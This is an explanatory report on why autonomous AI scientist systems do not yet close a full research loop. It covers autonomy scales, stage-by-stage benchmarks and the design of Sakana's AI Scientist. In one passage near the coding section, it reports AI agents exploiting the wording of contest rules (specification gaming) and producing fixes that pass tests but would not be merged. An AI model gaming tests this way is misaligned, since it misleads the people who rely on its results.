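# Why autonomous AI scientists do not yet sustain a full research cycle

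## What is an AI scientist, and when is its research loop closed?

An AI scientist is an AI system meant to carry a research project from a question to a written result with little or no human help. The ambition is decades old, but the current wave dates from about 2023, when language models became good enough at writing code and using software tools to run experiments. Ross King, who worked on the first robot scientists, argues that machines can already do the separate parts of science and that joining them is the unsolved problem. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), he judges that no system yet matches a first-rate human scientist on open-ended work.

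King uses the term "AI scientist" narrowly. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is very useful to biologists but is not an AI scientist in this sense, because people chose its problem, data and measure of success. A program that writes research papers isn't necessarily an AI scientist either.

### Models, agents, harnesses and verifiers

A language model is a program trained on a vast body of text to predict the next word or word fragment, and it produces text by repeating that prediction. An agent is a language model that acts in repeated steps, using tools such as a code runner or a web browser and receiving the result of each step. *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* (Bran, Cox and colleagues, 2024) describes this cycle in ChemCrow, an agent for chemistry. The model writes a thought about the state of the task, names a tool and an input for it, and stops.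 Ordinary software runs the tool and returns the result as an observation, and the model resumes with another thought.

That ordinary software is part of the harness, which gives the model its tools, memory, instructions and schedule. Hugging Face's glossary *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* reserves "harness" for the loop that calls the model and determines when to stop, and puts the instructions and tool descriptions under "scaffolding". The United Nations University report *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) uses "harness" for the whole layer around the model, including whatever lets an agent resume work after a break. The wider sense suits research better because a project can outlast any one session with the model, and its notes have to be kept between sessions.

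A verifier is whatever is used to judge whether a result is right or good, such as a proof checker, a test score, a laboratory assay or a reviewer. Some are far stronger than others. *Agent Systems for Academic Research Automation* (Beneventano, Neumarker et al., 2026) separates verification from critique. A second model that reads a draft may flag a claim that looks unsupported, but it needs the data, the code or a new measurement to tell whether the experiment ran correctly.

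In an early example of this problem, Bran and colleagues gave the same chemistry tasks to ChemCrow and to GPT-4 without tools, then had expert chemists and another language model grade the answers. The chemists preferred ChemCrow because its chemistry was more accurate, but the language model gave higher marks to GPT-4's answers, which were fluent and looked complete but were often wrong. Their explanation is that a grader without the knowledge to answer a question also lacks the knowledge to mark the answer. GPT-4 has long been superseded, but this explanation does not depend on its age.

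### The research loop

Suppose a researcher has a short script that trains a small language model on the works of Shakespeare in a few minutes. *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) mentions such a script as a possible starting point for its system. Training adjusts the model a little at each step. The researcher wonders whether it would help to use "warm-up", which means starting with very small adjustments and enlarging them over the first few hundred steps.

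The first stage is a literature search, which immediately leads the researcher to revise the question. Warm-up is common practice, so asking whether it helps is too broad. A narrower question might be whether it still helps in a model this small, and why. In the next stage, the researcher forms the hypothesis that large early adjustments damage the model before it has learned anything, and that warm-up prevents the damage. If so, the benefit of warm-up should grow with the size of the adjustments and vanish when they are small.

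The design stage now has a prediction that could fail. The design needs a baseline, which is the same script without warm-up, tuned by the researcher with equal care. It also needs several adjustment sizes, several random starting points for each, and a measure of error on text the model never saw in training. The experiment stage turns this plan into code and runs, which produce logs. In the analysis stage, the researcher uses the logs to judge the result and decide where to go next.

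| What the runs show | What it may mean | Where to go back to |
|---|---|---|
| Both versions give the same error to the last digit | The code never switched warm-up on | The code |
| The gap is smaller than the spread between random starts | There are too few runs to tell | The design |
| Warm-up wins, but the baseline was badly tuned | The comparison was unfair | The baseline |
| Warm-up helps equally at every adjustment size | The effect is real and the explanation is wrong | The hypothesis |
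| Warm-up makes no difference in careful, repeated runs | The idea fails at this scale | The question, or a different project |

Choosing the right row is hard because a flat result can come from a false idea, a bug or too few runs, and each calls for a different next step. King says that before systems can work with more autonomy, they still need, among other things, to be able to tell a failed theory from a failed experiment.

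Surveys divide the research loop into stages differently. In *A Survey of AI Scientists*, Tie, Zhou and Sun (2025) use six stages and find that most of the roughly 50 systems they examined did well at only two or three. Two of the stages concern writing, and none is devoted solely to interpreting results, the step that makes the process a loop.

### What "autonomous" can mean

People call a system autonomous when it runs all the stages of research without help, when its results change its later decisions, or when it produces findings that outsiders can check and use. A system can have one of these properties without having all three. A script that trains two versions of a model overnight, draws a graph and fills in a paper template runs every stage unaided, but its results cannot change what it does next. An automatic tuner responds to results, but only by choosing the next setting to try.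 A scientist with a room full of assistants produces findings that others can use, but does not work without help.

Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, divide autonomy more finely, into five questions: who picks the problem or the next action, who judges whether the evidence suffices, whether the system runs experiments without step-by-step approval, whether it revises hypotheses in response to results, and whether its makers disclose enough for an outsider to retrace the work. A system that runs experiments on its own may still be poor at judging their results.

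Ding and colleagues also distinguish mechanical from validated feedback loops. In a mechanical loop, an internal score triggers the next step. For example, the system keeps warm-up because the error fell. In a validated loop, something outside the system, such as a physical measurement or an independent checker, determines whether a result revises the next hypothesis. Of the 24 systems they coded, nine were listed as having a closed loop. Seven of these loops were mechanical, and one was claimed by the developers but not supported by the released material. Only CAMEO, a materials-research platform from 2020 that predates language-model agents, had a validated loop, because it used physical measurements to select each next experiment. ChatBattery, a more recent system, sent a battery material to a laboratory, but only to confirm its final candidate, so it did not count as having a validated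 loop.

These counts are rough. A second person labelled ten of the systems from their abstracts and agreed with the first on the level of autonomy for only half of them. The sample also leans heavily towards machine-learning research, where physical checks are rare.

### Workflow closure and scientific closure

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Workflow Closure Is Not Scientific Closure in Auto-Research Systems*, offer a pair of definitions that give the word "solved" a usable meaning. A system achieves workflow closure when it runs the whole pipeline, from idea through experiment to writing and evaluation, with no human intervention within a cycle, and when its own evaluations feed into its next decisions. Scientific closure concerns what happens to the output, and it has three conditions:

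- The output has to answer to several aims that do not reduce to one score.
- Validators that are not functionally the same as the producer have to check it.
- The research community has to be able to contest it, reuse it and build it into its own work.

In the warm-up example, a system reaches workflow closure if it finds and keeps a change that lowers the error, writes a paper, has a language model review the paper and uses the review to choose its next idea. For scientific closure, the change should also still be an improvement on other texts and after accounting for the computing it uses. Someone with separate code should get the same result, and people who train small models should be able to find the claim, dispute it and use it.

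One objection is that human science also relies on proxies and imperfect peer review. Wang and colleagues concede this, and add that much machine-learning work by people would fail their community condition too. They answer that rival laboratories, different instruments and different incentives create friction in human science, whereas an automated loop can go from idea to finished paper without any. That seems right as far as it goes, but many published papers miss this standard, and a fair comparison has to apply it to both human and automated research.

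A separate worry about the community condition is that uptake takes years and depends on other people. Instead of acceptance, Wang and colleagues ask only that a system release its claims with evidence, code, known failures and a way for outsiders to reproduce or challenge them. An observer can check this on the day of release.

None of this requires removing people. Wang and colleagues want systems to execute research on their own while outside judges keep control over what counts as knowledge. By this test, the problem is solved when a system can sustain workflow closure on open questions and its results regularly meet the conditions for scientific closure. None of the 21 systems in their audit fully met even one of those conditions. But they also describe Robin, a drug-discovery system in which laboratory assays must confirm a candidate before the loop treats it as valid, so independent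 validation, at least, is achievable.

### From robot scientists to paper-writing agents

Programs that reason about scientific data go back to the 1960s, when DENDRAL inferred the structures of molecules from chemical measurements. Such programs mostly worked on data that people supplied, but Adam, a robotic laboratory in Wales that started up at the end of 2005, ran its own experiments. *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010) describes how Adam searched a logical model of yeast metabolism for enzymes that yeast must have but whose genes nobody had identified. It looked up genes for the same enzymes in other organisms and selected similar yeast genes as candidates. Then it grew yeast strains that lacked a candidate gene, with and without particular nutrients, and compared their growth with that of normal yeast.

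Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes and confirmed 12. Researchers verified three of the conclusions by hand and found support for six more in the literature. One conclusion, that a certain gene encodes the enzyme glutaminase, was wrong, or at least premature. Adam's growth data fitted it, but the gene also encodes part of a protein that regulates metabolism, which could explain the same growth. Adam's model could not represent that kind of regulation, so Adam could not have found this explanation by running more cycles.

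Its successor, Eve, searched for drugs. *Cheaper faster drug development validated by the repositioning of drugs* (Williams, Bilsland and colleagues, 2015) describes how Eve screened part of a chemical library, retested the hits, learned a formula linking structure to activity, and used the formula to choose the next 64 compounds. Eve's best-known finding is that the anti-cancer compound TNP-470 strongly inhibits an enzyme of a malaria parasite. That finding came from screening and retesting, not from the learning cycle, so a discovery does not by itself show that the research loop was closed.

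Language models began running laboratory experiments in 2023. *Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues, 2023) describes Coscientist, a system in which GPT-4 searched the web, read equipment manuals, wrote code and ran reactions on a liquid-handling robot. In one run it used a wrong command name for a heating module, looked up the manual, corrected the code and made the intended products. People moved the plates by hand but made no decisions. ChemCrow, from the same year, made an insect repellent and three known catalysts on a robotic platform, adjusting its procedures until the platform accepted them. Both agents corrected errors in the instructions they sent to the equipment, but neither had to give up a hypothesis in these syntheses.

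In the first AI Scientist paper, published in August 2024, Lu and colleagues reported a system that took machine-learning projects from idea to automated review for less than $15 a paper. In 2025 a paper by its successor passed peer review at a workshop of a leading conference, according to Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025). *Nature* published the work in March 2026 as *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026). Meanwhile, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, a few hundred lines of code that reduce the loop to four steps: change the training code, test it, keep or discard the change, and repeat. Developers copied it widely. Wang and colleagues surveyed more than 100 papers and code repositories, mostly from 2025 and 2026. In December 2026, Guo, Di and colleagues still called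 the literature fragmented in *Autonomous scientific discovery* (2026).

### A scale of autonomy

King's scale has six levels, and it measures how much people intervene.

| Level | What the system does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0: none | Calculates or searches on request | Everything else |
| 1: task | Performs one bounded task, such as analysing a dataset | Define the task and interpret the result |
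| 2: workflow | Links several tasks and may propose hypotheses | Select, approve and intervene repeatedly |
| 3: closed loop | Chooses and runs experiments and updates a model, within a fixed question | Set the objective, the allowed actions and the limits |
| 4: research programme | Forms its own sub-questions and hypotheses within a broad field | Set high-level goals, resources and review points |
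| 5: open-ended | Identifies important problems and invents concepts and methods | Do not intervene in the discovery process |

Adam and Karpathy's loop fit level 3. The AI Scientist is harder to place because it generates its own ideas and writes up its conclusions, as a level 4 system would, but starts from a code template that people supply.

The same level number means different things on different scales. Ding and colleagues put The AI Scientist at level 4, the second-highest level on their scale, because its results feed back into its next step. *AutoResearch AI* (2026) uses a scale from 0 to 4, based on who controls the workflow, who validates the results and who takes responsibility. It places most current work at levels 1 and 2, where people still direct the research.

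A high autonomy level does not mean the science is good. King points out that a level 3 system may make an important discovery while a level 5 system produces trivial or incorrect work. King therefore wants developers to report autonomy separately from capability and reliability. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) also distinguishes acting without the user from performing well on tests, and notes that most evaluations of autonomy still rely on capability tests.

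## How well does AI handle each stage of research separately?

Most tests of research ability cover one stage at a time, and AI does much better at some stages than at others. In 2026 it is best at writing and running code towards a fixed target that a program can check. It is weaker at deciding what to try, designing an experiment that would settle a question, and telling good work from bad. Models change so quickly that a score is of little use without the model's name and the date.

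### Finding and synthesising literature

An agent searches the literature by turning a question into queries, sending them to scholarly databases and judging the results. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) describes an early version. The agent could search by keyword, look up a paper or list a paper's references, and it used earlier results to choose each action. It gathered up to 120 papers on a topic. The model then scored each paper from 1 to 10 based on its relevance, whether it reported experiments and how likely it was to inspire new projects.

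Newer systems add a check for prior art. *ResearchStudio-Idea* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that queries six databases. It splits a claim of novelty into problem framing, core mechanism, key insight and field of application, then compares each part with earlier papers. Every significant claim in its output must either trace back to a retrieved record or be labelled as supplied by the model. Ordinary software enforces this rule because a model can ignore an instruction to follow it.

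It is hard to score whether an agent finds the right papers, since there is no agreed list of right papers. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, use the choices of human researchers as the standard. They froze the literature of four areas of computer science at the end of 2025 and had agents write research proposals from it. Then they compared the proposals with papers that researchers in the same areas published between January and August 2026. For any two documents, they calculated how far the citation lists overlap:

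overlap = (works that both cite) ÷ (works that at least one cites)

Two documents that each cite 20 works and share five of them cite 35 distinct works in total, so their overlap is 5/35, or 14%. The benchmark pairs each document with its closest match in the other group and averages the overlaps in both directions, so a group of agents cannot score well by covering only one part of a field. The human papers scored between 16% and 21% against one another. On average, the agents scored about 26% of the human level.

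The agents' reading was often repetitive when they knew only the name of the area. Giving each agent a topic could make the group's citations as varied as the human researchers' citations, but did much less to make them more similar to those citations.

This score measures which papers an agent chose, so an agent that misunderstands what it reads can still score well. The test also includes small, fast models such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, so the figures may understate what the strongest systems can do.

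### Generating hypotheses

The usual method is to generate many ideas, remove the duplicates and rank the rest. In the 2024 study, Si and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 4,000 short ideas on each of seven topics, all about better ways to prompt language models. Each request included ten of the retrieved papers and the titles of all earlier ideas, with an instruction not to repeat them. Even so, only about 200 of each 4,000 ideas were distinct, and the share of new ideas kept falling, so asking for more would have added little. The same model then ranked the distinct ideas in a five-round tournament, comparing pairs with similar scores.

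To test the winners, Si and colleagues paid 49 researchers to write one idea each and 79 to review ideas without knowing their source. The reviewers saw 49 human ideas, 49 AI ideas, and 49 AI ideas that one of the study's authors had picked by hand from the agent's output. A language model had put all the ideas into the same style so that the wording would not reveal the source. Across 298 reviews, the human ideas averaged 4.84 out of 10 for novelty, the AI ideas 5.64, and the hand-picked AI ideas 5.81. The AI ideas scored slightly lower than the human ideas on feasibility, 6.34 against 6.61, but the difference could be due to chance.

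The human writers may not have offered their best ideas. Of the 49, 37 thought of their idea during the study, and on average they ranked it only in the top 43% of their past ideas.

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, then had people carry out the ideas. Each of 43 researchers chose a topic and received a random idea on it, without being told its source. AI had generated 24 of the ideas, and people had written the other 19. The researchers each wrote the code and a four-page paper, spending 103 hours on average. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. Then 58 reviewers scored the finished projects, also without knowing the source of the ideas.

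| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on every measure, erasing the AI ideas' lead on each one. The human ideas scored higher afterwards, but with only 43 projects that difference could be due to chance.

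The fall seems to have happened because reviewers, once they saw results, noticed weaknesses they had overlooked in the proposals. In the first round of reviews, overall scores correlated strongly with excitement (0.85) but hardly at all with feasibility (0.10). Careless execution doesn't seem to explain the fall, because reviewers gave both groups the same marks for code quality and nearly the same for faithfulness to the original idea.

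Both studies covered one kind of machine-learning research and used a model from 2024, so their scores are out of date. *IdeaTaste*, from November 2026, partly repeats the comparison with newer models. A language model summarised each proposal and each paper under five headings (type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan), and a second step checked which headings matched. Rare matches count for more. If *p* is the fraction of human papers that share a given heading with a similar human paper, the heading has weight −log₂ *p*. A heading that half of the papers share has weight 1, and one that 1 in 32 share has weight 5.

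On this measure, the agents reached 18% of the human level. The human level is low, between 11% and 14%, because researchers in the same field mostly do different things. The agents often arrived at the same problems and motivations as human researchers, but much less often at the same approach or plan. The two models trained before 2026 matched more human ideas than the later ones.

A proposal that matches no published paper could still be a good idea that nobody has had yet. Zhong and colleagues tested this by asking experts to review proposals and papers blind, and the unmatched proposals did worst. AI proposals in general came closest to the human papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. The comparison somewhat favours the papers, because the human researchers had already done the work and could drop what failed. Nobody has yet carried out these AI proposals,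 as was done in the second half of the earlier experiment.

Other evidence suggests that sounding novel is a poor sign of a useful idea. *HindSight* (2026) compared 200 AI-generated ideas with papers that appeared later, and the ideas that an AI judge rated as more novel were less likely to match those papers (correlation −0.29). *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) found that collections of AI ideas covered a narrower range of research types than collections of human ideas.

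The agent software around a model can matter as much as the model itself. *Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 6,000 blind comparisons of AI-generated ideas from 105 computer scientists. GPT-5.1 led the ranking, which was published in August. DeepSeek V3.2 ranked seventh on its own but second inside the agent AI-Researcher, a gain of 177 Elo points. With a gap of that size, the higher-rated system is expected to win about 73% of comparisons against the lower-rated one. Every other agent built on DeepSeek V3.2 did worse than the model alone, so adding steps for reflection and revision does not guarantee better ideas.

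Zhao and colleagues looked for what good ideas have in common in 1,947 conference papers, some celebrated and some rejected. They found 15 recurring patterns, such as splitting a problem into parts, but the rejected papers used the same patterns as the successful ones. A model that has learned these patterns may therefore still apply them badly. Their system, which guides a model with the patterns, beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 working without them, but only AI judges scored the results.

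### Designing experiments

In most systems, a model designs an experiment by filling in a template. Si and colleagues used a template with sections for a step-by-step plan, test cases and a fallback in case the idea failed.

A research plan has no answer key, so testers either ask experts to judge it or have someone carry it out. The execution study gives some evidence of what happens when plans are carried out. Its participants changed both human and AI ideas, mostly in details such as the choice of datasets and baselines. The finished projects therefore benefited from an expert's repairs to the design, which an autonomous system would have had to make itself.

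Models do worse when experts judge their work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports on tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In one test, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. The researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

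An evaluation is a demanding kind of experiment because it has to measure the intended ability, leave no easy shortcut, and be neither trivial nor impossible. A design can read well and still fail on any of these. METR's staff specialize in evaluations and hold them to high standards, so the result may not carry over to simpler designs. But it dates from November 2026, and it fits the finding in *IdeaTaste* that agents come closer to human researchers on problems than on plans.

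### Writing and running code

Coding is the easiest stage to test because a computer can run the code. An agent writes a program, runs it, reads the error messages, edits the program and runs it again. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes Terminal-Bench, a standard set of 89 tasks in scientific computing, machine learning, security and other fields. Each task has an instruction, a sealed computing environment, tests that check the result and a reference solution. Terminal-Bench-Science applies the same approach to scientific work.

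Other benchmarks test whether agents can reproduce published research. *AI Scientists Fail Without Strong Implementation Capability* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) collects scores that are useful mainly as a record of the field in 2024 and early 2025.

| Benchmark | What the agent has to do | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaperBench | Reproduce a machine-learning paper from scratch | OpenAI o1 | 26% |
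| CORE-Bench, medium difficulty | Rerun a paper's computations and answer questions about the output | GPT-4o | 55.6% |
| SciReplicate-Bench | Write code for an algorithm from its description in a paper | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 39% |
| MLE-Bench | Win a medal in past data-science competitions | OpenAI o1-preview | 16.9% |

PaperBench also scores the parts of a reproduction separately. OpenAI o1 earned 43.4% of the marks for writing the necessary code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned 1.8% of the marks for getting the code to run properly and 0.7% of the marks for matching the paper's results. Zhu and colleagues concluded that implementation limited AI scientists more than ideas did. That was a fair conclusion in May 2025, but models have since improved most at implementation.

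A popular test in 2026 is the speedrun, in which an agent modifies a training script so that it reaches a fixed standard in as little time or as few steps as possible. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had agents try to reduce the number of steps needed to train a small language model to a set error. They started from 3,290 steps, when the latest claimed record was 2,600, and the company reported how much of the 690-step gap each one closed. GPT-5.5, in 18th place, got down to 3,234 steps, closing 8.1% of the gap. An agent ranked above it had reached 3,240 steps after 24 hours, but it kept working for 3.7 days and closed 28.4%.

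METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results software can verify. METR based this judgment mainly on a low-budget version of the same speedrun and on information from Anthropic, which makes both models and had a chance to edit METR's summary.

METR's pilot experiment *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published on November 30, 2026, measured how much a better model helps people with a research task. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new data. METR randomly assigned each of them to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

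Random assignment makes this better evidence than researchers' own estimates of the time they saved. But the experiment compares one model with another, so the 1.8 figure does not show how much faster people work with AI than without it. The figure also counts only human hours on a single task with a clear target. METR describes its research notes as unpolished, and this one tests the method as much as the models.

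The typical remaining error is code that passes its tests but is not good enough to use. In March 2026, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* examined AI agents' fixes for problems in real software projects. The projects' maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed the automatic tests.

Agents can also satisfy a test in ways that defeat its purpose. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a contest in which Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 tried to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy as fast as possible. Fable 5 did best both at the task and at exploiting the wording of the rules.

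### Analysing data

To analyze data, an agent usually writes more code to load it, look for errors and gaps, and fit a model or run a statistical test. The agent then reads the resulting numbers and graphs. The code can finish without an error message and still give the wrong answer, for example because the agent treated a faulty instrument reading as a real effect.

*SciWorkBench* (2026) tests AI agents in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics. Its tasks start from raw or imperfect data, and the agent has to handle uncertainty and false signals to reach a conclusion that the evidence supports. These tasks are closer to laboratory practice than a test with clean data and one correct numerical answer.

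The research group Epoch AI has tried models on its own work, much of which is analysing data about the AI industry. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest-ranked models in Epoch's index of benchmark results in November 2026, so a leading benchmark score does not guarantee that a model's work will meet that standard.

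### Reviewing finished work

An AI reviewer reads a paper and fills in a review form with comments and scores. Si and colleagues found in 2024 that models were poor at predicting a paper's score directly but better at comparing two papers. Given one accepted and one rejected conference submission, Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the accepted one 71.4% of the time.

The same model did much worse at judging ideas without results. When separating the top quarter of ideas in the study from the bottom quarter, it agreed with the human reviewers 53.3% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The reviewer built into the first AI Scientist agreed with them 43.3% of the time. But the human reviewers agreed with one another only 56.1% of the time, so there was little consensus for a model to match.

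Zhu and colleagues used a specialised AI reviewer to assess 28 papers by five AI scientists. It rejected all of them and found weak experiments in each. There were no human reviews for comparison, so these results may reflect the reviewer's habits as much as the papers' quality. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* cites earlier work in which AI reviews focused too much on technical correctness and too little on novelty.

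Tests from 2026 measured how well AI models evaluate ideas and arguments. In *Ideation Arena*, the best of 14 AI judges agreed with the researchers on the overall quality of ideas 72.56% of the time. The judges had particular trouble assessing feasibility, which is also where ideas tend to fail when someone carries them out. In METR's November tests, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

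### Unevenness within a single stage

Dividing research into six stages hides a good deal of variation. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides the work of researchers at a leading AI company into more than 60 tasks, grouped in six categories. It is named after O\*NET, a US database that breaks about 1,000 occupations into tasks. The category for running experiments, for instance, has separate tasks for watching a training run for problems, keeping the hardware working, and keeping a finished model available to its users.

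Epoch rated each task from 0 to 5 according to how far the AI of June 2026 had automated it. A 0 means AI adds nothing, a 2 means it speeds up parts of the work while a person leads, and a 3 means it does large parts of the work under close direction. A 4 means it completes most of the task from a general request, with a person supervising, and a 5 means it needs little or no human help. Epoch calls the ratings subjective and invites corrections.

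The scale distinguishes different kinds of success. An agent that spends days improving a training script from one instruction is working at 4 or 5. In METR's pilot, where participants were still directing the work, AI was at about 3. A model whose evaluation designs no specialist would use is at 1 at best. All three could reasonably be called "experiments", but their average rating wouldn't accurately describe any of them. Epoch split a task in two whenever its parts seemed likely to be automated at very different times. It was especially careful with tasks that require research taste, where people disagree most about what AI can do.

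### Why good stage scores do not add up

Each of these tests supplies something that a real project would have to get right at an earlier stage. *Ideation Arena* gives every system the reference list of a published paper with at least ten citations. That list already contains the relevant literature, and the paper's success shows that the topic had room for a new method. In the execution study, human experts turned the AI's ideas into working experiments. PaperBench supplies the idea, the method and the result to aim for. The speedruns and METR's pilot start from a working script and a number to improve, and an AI reviewer starts from a finished paper.

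A stage score therefore measures how often the output is right when the input is right. A whole project depends on that at every stage, and also on the system noticing when an input is wrong. Suppose an agent runs the warm-up experiment with a badly tuned baseline. The code runs without errors, the analysis correctly reports that the version with warm-up did better, and the reviewer finds a clear paper with sound statistics. The paper's conclusion is false because of the baseline, even though every stage produced what its own benchmark rewards.

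To catch the mistake, the agent would have to notice during the analysis that something was wrong. *SciWorkBench* partly tests this ability by supplying imperfect data, but it covers only the analysis, so it doesn't measure whether the agent would go back, fix the baseline and rerun the experiment.

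## How do end-to-end systems work, and what have they produced?

The AI Scientist is the best-documented system that runs every stage of research in order. The Tokyo company Sakana AI built it with researchers at the University of Oxford, the University of British Columbia and the Vector Institute. It does only machine-learning research, where an experiment is a computer program and needs no laboratory. In its template mode, from 2024, people supply a topic and a working program that trains a small model. *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025) introduced a template-free mode, in which the system writes the first program itself.

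### Ideas and experiments

In both modes, a language model proposes ideas, and the harness saves them in an archive that the model uses when proposing more. In the template mode, each entry has a title, a hypothesis, an experimental plan, and the model's own scores out of ten for interest, novelty and feasibility. The model then searches Semantic Scholar, a database of papers, for up to ten rounds, and the system discards any idea that too closely resembles existing work. In the template-free mode, the model drafts something closer to a paper's abstract, with a problem, a method and an expected result, and searches the literature while drafting.

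The template mode runs experiments one after another. The model plans up to five, and a coding assistant called Aider edits the supplied program for each. If the program crashes, Aider receives the error message and has up to four more attempts. The results go into a journal, which the model uses to plan the next experiment and later to write the paper. The system follows only one line of work, so it can't switch to another if an early choice was poor.

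The template-free mode replaces this line with a tree, in which each node is one attempt at an experiment. A managing agent divides the work into four stages:

1. The system gets a basic prototype to run.
2. It tunes the settings until training is stable and the code works on at least two datasets.
3. It carries out the main research plan until the computing budget for the stage runs out.
4. It runs ablations, which remove or change parts of the method to find out which ones matter.

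Each stage builds its own tree. When a stage ends, a language model picks the most promising node as the starting point for the next stage, and the system discards the other nodes.

To make a node, Claude Sonnet 4 writes a plan and the code for it, and the harness runs the code for up to an hour. If the code finishes, the system draws graphs from the saved numbers, and GPT-4o checks the graphs for faults such as a missing legend or a misleading axis. The node counts as buggy if the code crashes or a graph has a fault. The harness then picks several nodes to build on in parallel. With a fixed probability it picks a buggy node to repair. Otherwise, GPT-4o chooses a working node to improve, based on its results, how its training progressed and the quality of its graphs. Some nodes only repeat an earlier experiment from different random starting points, so the paper can report an average and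 a spread.

### One idea in the tree

Lu and colleagues published the tree from a real run. The run's topic was shortcuts, features that let a neural network get the right answer for the wrong reason. For instance, if most of the 3s in a set of handwritten digits are red, a network can learn to recognise red and ignore the shape. Networks often learn such easy features first, so the idea was to test whether slowing down learning in particular parts of the network made it rely less on the shortcut.

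In the first node, the system built a set of coloured digits and tried the idea on it. In later nodes, it fixed a crash in training, tuned the strength of the slowdown, and balanced the data so that every combination of colour and digit was present. In others, it added a set of celebrity photographs and a set of bird photographs, and replaced a skewed division of the data with a balanced one. In the last stage, it varied parts of the method, such as the length of a warm-up period.

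Each node stores its code, plan, running time, measurements and any error message. It also stores a code critique from OpenAI's o3, the graphs with GPT-4o's comments, and a final label of buggy or not buggy. This record lets the system abandon a failing version of an experiment and return to an earlier one, a limited form of backtracking.

The search is limited because every node in the tree serves the same idea. In the warm-up example, the system could go back to the code, the design or the baseline, but no step leads from the experiments back to the hypothesis or the question. If the idea fails, the system can report the failure, but it does not form and test a new hypothesis to explain it. The prompt for identifying an experiment's biggest problem also includes an instruction to leave statistical rigour for later, so a result that might be noise can still guide the search.

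### Writing and reviewing the paper

When the experiments end, the system combines their results into a few figures, and a reasoning model such as OpenAI's o1 writes the paper. It revises the draft several times in response to formatting errors and GPT-4o's comments on whether each caption matches its figure. The process from idea to paper takes anywhere from several hours to more than 15 hours.

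The last component, the Automated Reviewer, uses OpenAI's o4-mini to read the finished PDF and fill in a review form based on the guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. It does this five times, and then a model acting as a senior reviewer combines the reviews into one decision.

Lu and colleagues tested the reviewer on past submissions to ICLR, another leading conference, whose decisions are public. On papers from 2025, which o4-mini could not have seen in training, the reviewer's balanced accuracy was 66%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of accepted papers that the reviewer also accepts and the share of rejected papers that it also rejects. Human reviewers also scored 66% in a 2021 NeurIPS experiment in which two committees judged the same papers. The comparison is inexact because the papers came from different conferences.

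The Automated Reviewer and the human reviewers scored equally but made opposite errors. The Automated Reviewer turned down 17% of the papers that the conference had accepted and passed 52% of those the conference had rejected. Human reviewers turned down 52% of the accepted papers and passed 17% of the rejected ones. The Automated Reviewer's 52% pass rate for rejected papers is a problem because an AI scientist needs its reviewer mainly to stop bad papers.

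### The workshop test

Lu and colleagues also submitted papers to human reviewers at an ICLR 2025 workshop called "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", which invites negative results in deep learning. The organisers and a university ethics board gave permission. Workshops are easier to get into than their host conferences, and this one accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers came from an AI system, but not which ones.

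Three of the papers were from The AI Scientist. One reported a negative result about a technique meant to help neural networks generalise. It received scores of 6, 7 and 6, averaging 6.33, which was above the average acceptance threshold and put it in the top 45% of submissions. The organisers said they would very likely have accepted it, but Lu and colleagues withdrew it, as they had agreed in advance to do with every AI-generated paper. The other two papers did not meet the bar for acceptance. Lu and colleagues also reviewed the three papers themselves and judged that one met the workshop's standard but none met the main conference's.

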